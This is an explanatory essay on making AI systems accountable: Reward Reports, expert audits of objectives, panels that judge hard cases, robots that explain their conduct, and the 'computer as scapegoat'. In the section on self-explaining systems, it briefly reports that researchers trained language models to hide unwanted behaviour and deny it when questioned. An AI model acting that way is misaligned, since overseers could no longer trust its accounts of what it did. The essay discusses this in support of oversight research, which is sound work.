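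The implementation section instead describes the reward as based on minimising safety risk. A reader can't tell whether the system would choose a dull, safe answer over a lively one with a small risk. The report leaves blank the question of how designers measured the reward, and it notes that Meta had not explained how often it would retrain the model. Users had no direct way to challenge the chatbot beyond voting on messages and leaving comments.

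A regulator would know from these gaps what to ask next. But Gilbert and colleagues could not fill them, even though Meta's designers helped prepare the report. An uncooperative company could leave many more blanks, or write vague answers that outsiders could not check.

There is little evidence that Reward Reports are being used. Gilbert and colleagues opened a public collection that anyone could contribute to, and their paper includes three other examples: a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. There seems to be no record of a company regularly publishing Reward Reports for its own products. Gilbert and colleagues also did not test whether readers of a report could predict a system's behaviour or notice a bad objective. The detailed format suits an auditor better than a passenger, although its plain statement of the goal could help both.

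### Auditors who act for users

If most people will never read such documents, experts could read them instead. Shen and colleagues examined how well this would work, using two checklists for governments that buy AI systems, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. They assumed that governments had enough qualified experts and asked what those experts could check.

Experts can only partly assess objectives. They can split a task such as driving into parts and test each one, and they can calculate the best available compromises between several aims so that officials can choose among them. But they have no general way to measure whether a technical objective matches a policy goal. Shen and colleagues give the example of a designer who defines safe driving as always giving way, and produces a car that never turns at a busy junction. Experts also struggle to explain how changing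 an objective would alter behaviour, or to separate the objective's effects from those of the training data.

Muslimani and colleagues' coefficient partly measures how well a system's objective matches people's preferences, but an auditor who used it would still have to choose whose preferences to collect. An auditor paid by the company may be tempted to collect the company's preferences.

Burton and colleagues suggest that, before a system is built, teams of engineers, lawyers and others judge difficult cases from simulations, such as whether a car may break the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. The members should have nothing to gain from the outcome. They would compare their judgements with their wider principles and revise either until the two are consistent. This would give designers more control over the result and leave them less able to claim that they had not considered a case. Burton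 and colleagues acknowledge that the process would not settle who is responsible for problems that arise after the design stage, and that regulators should ideally supervise it.

Auditors reduce the need for users to understand objectives, but users must still be able to tell auditors what matters. CK didn't need mathematics to know that something was wrong with an assessment that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

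### Systems that give their own accounts

Cranefield and Oren consider whether software could answer questions about its conduct directly. In their imagined example, robots from several countries help after an earthquake, and one delivers medical supplies hours late. When a human operator asks why, the robot replies that it made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot cites a rule that allows such requests only if the current map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old.

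The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots, orders more mapping flights, and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for them. A few days later, several drones break down. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician. The inquiry leads to changes in the rules for both people and machines.

An exchange like this would suit users much better than a formula, because they could ask about the event that concerns them. But the robot in the example follows a written rule that it can quote. A neural network trained to maximise a return may have no such rule, and its explanation may not describe what caused its behaviour. Researchers have trained language models to hide unwanted behaviour and deny it when questioned.

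Cranefield and Oren present their paper as a research agenda, not a working system. They leave open what records a system should keep and how it should summarise them. Summaries are needed because few people could analyse a complete log. They also want tests of whether a system's account soundly explains what it did.

Explanations generated by software could also strengthen a barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat, in which people blame the computer for harm. If a driverless taxi generates an apology and an explanation for a cyclist it has injured, the taxi company may find it easier to treat the matter as closed. The taxi can't pay her compensation or lose a licence, so she still needs a person or company that must answer for the injury.
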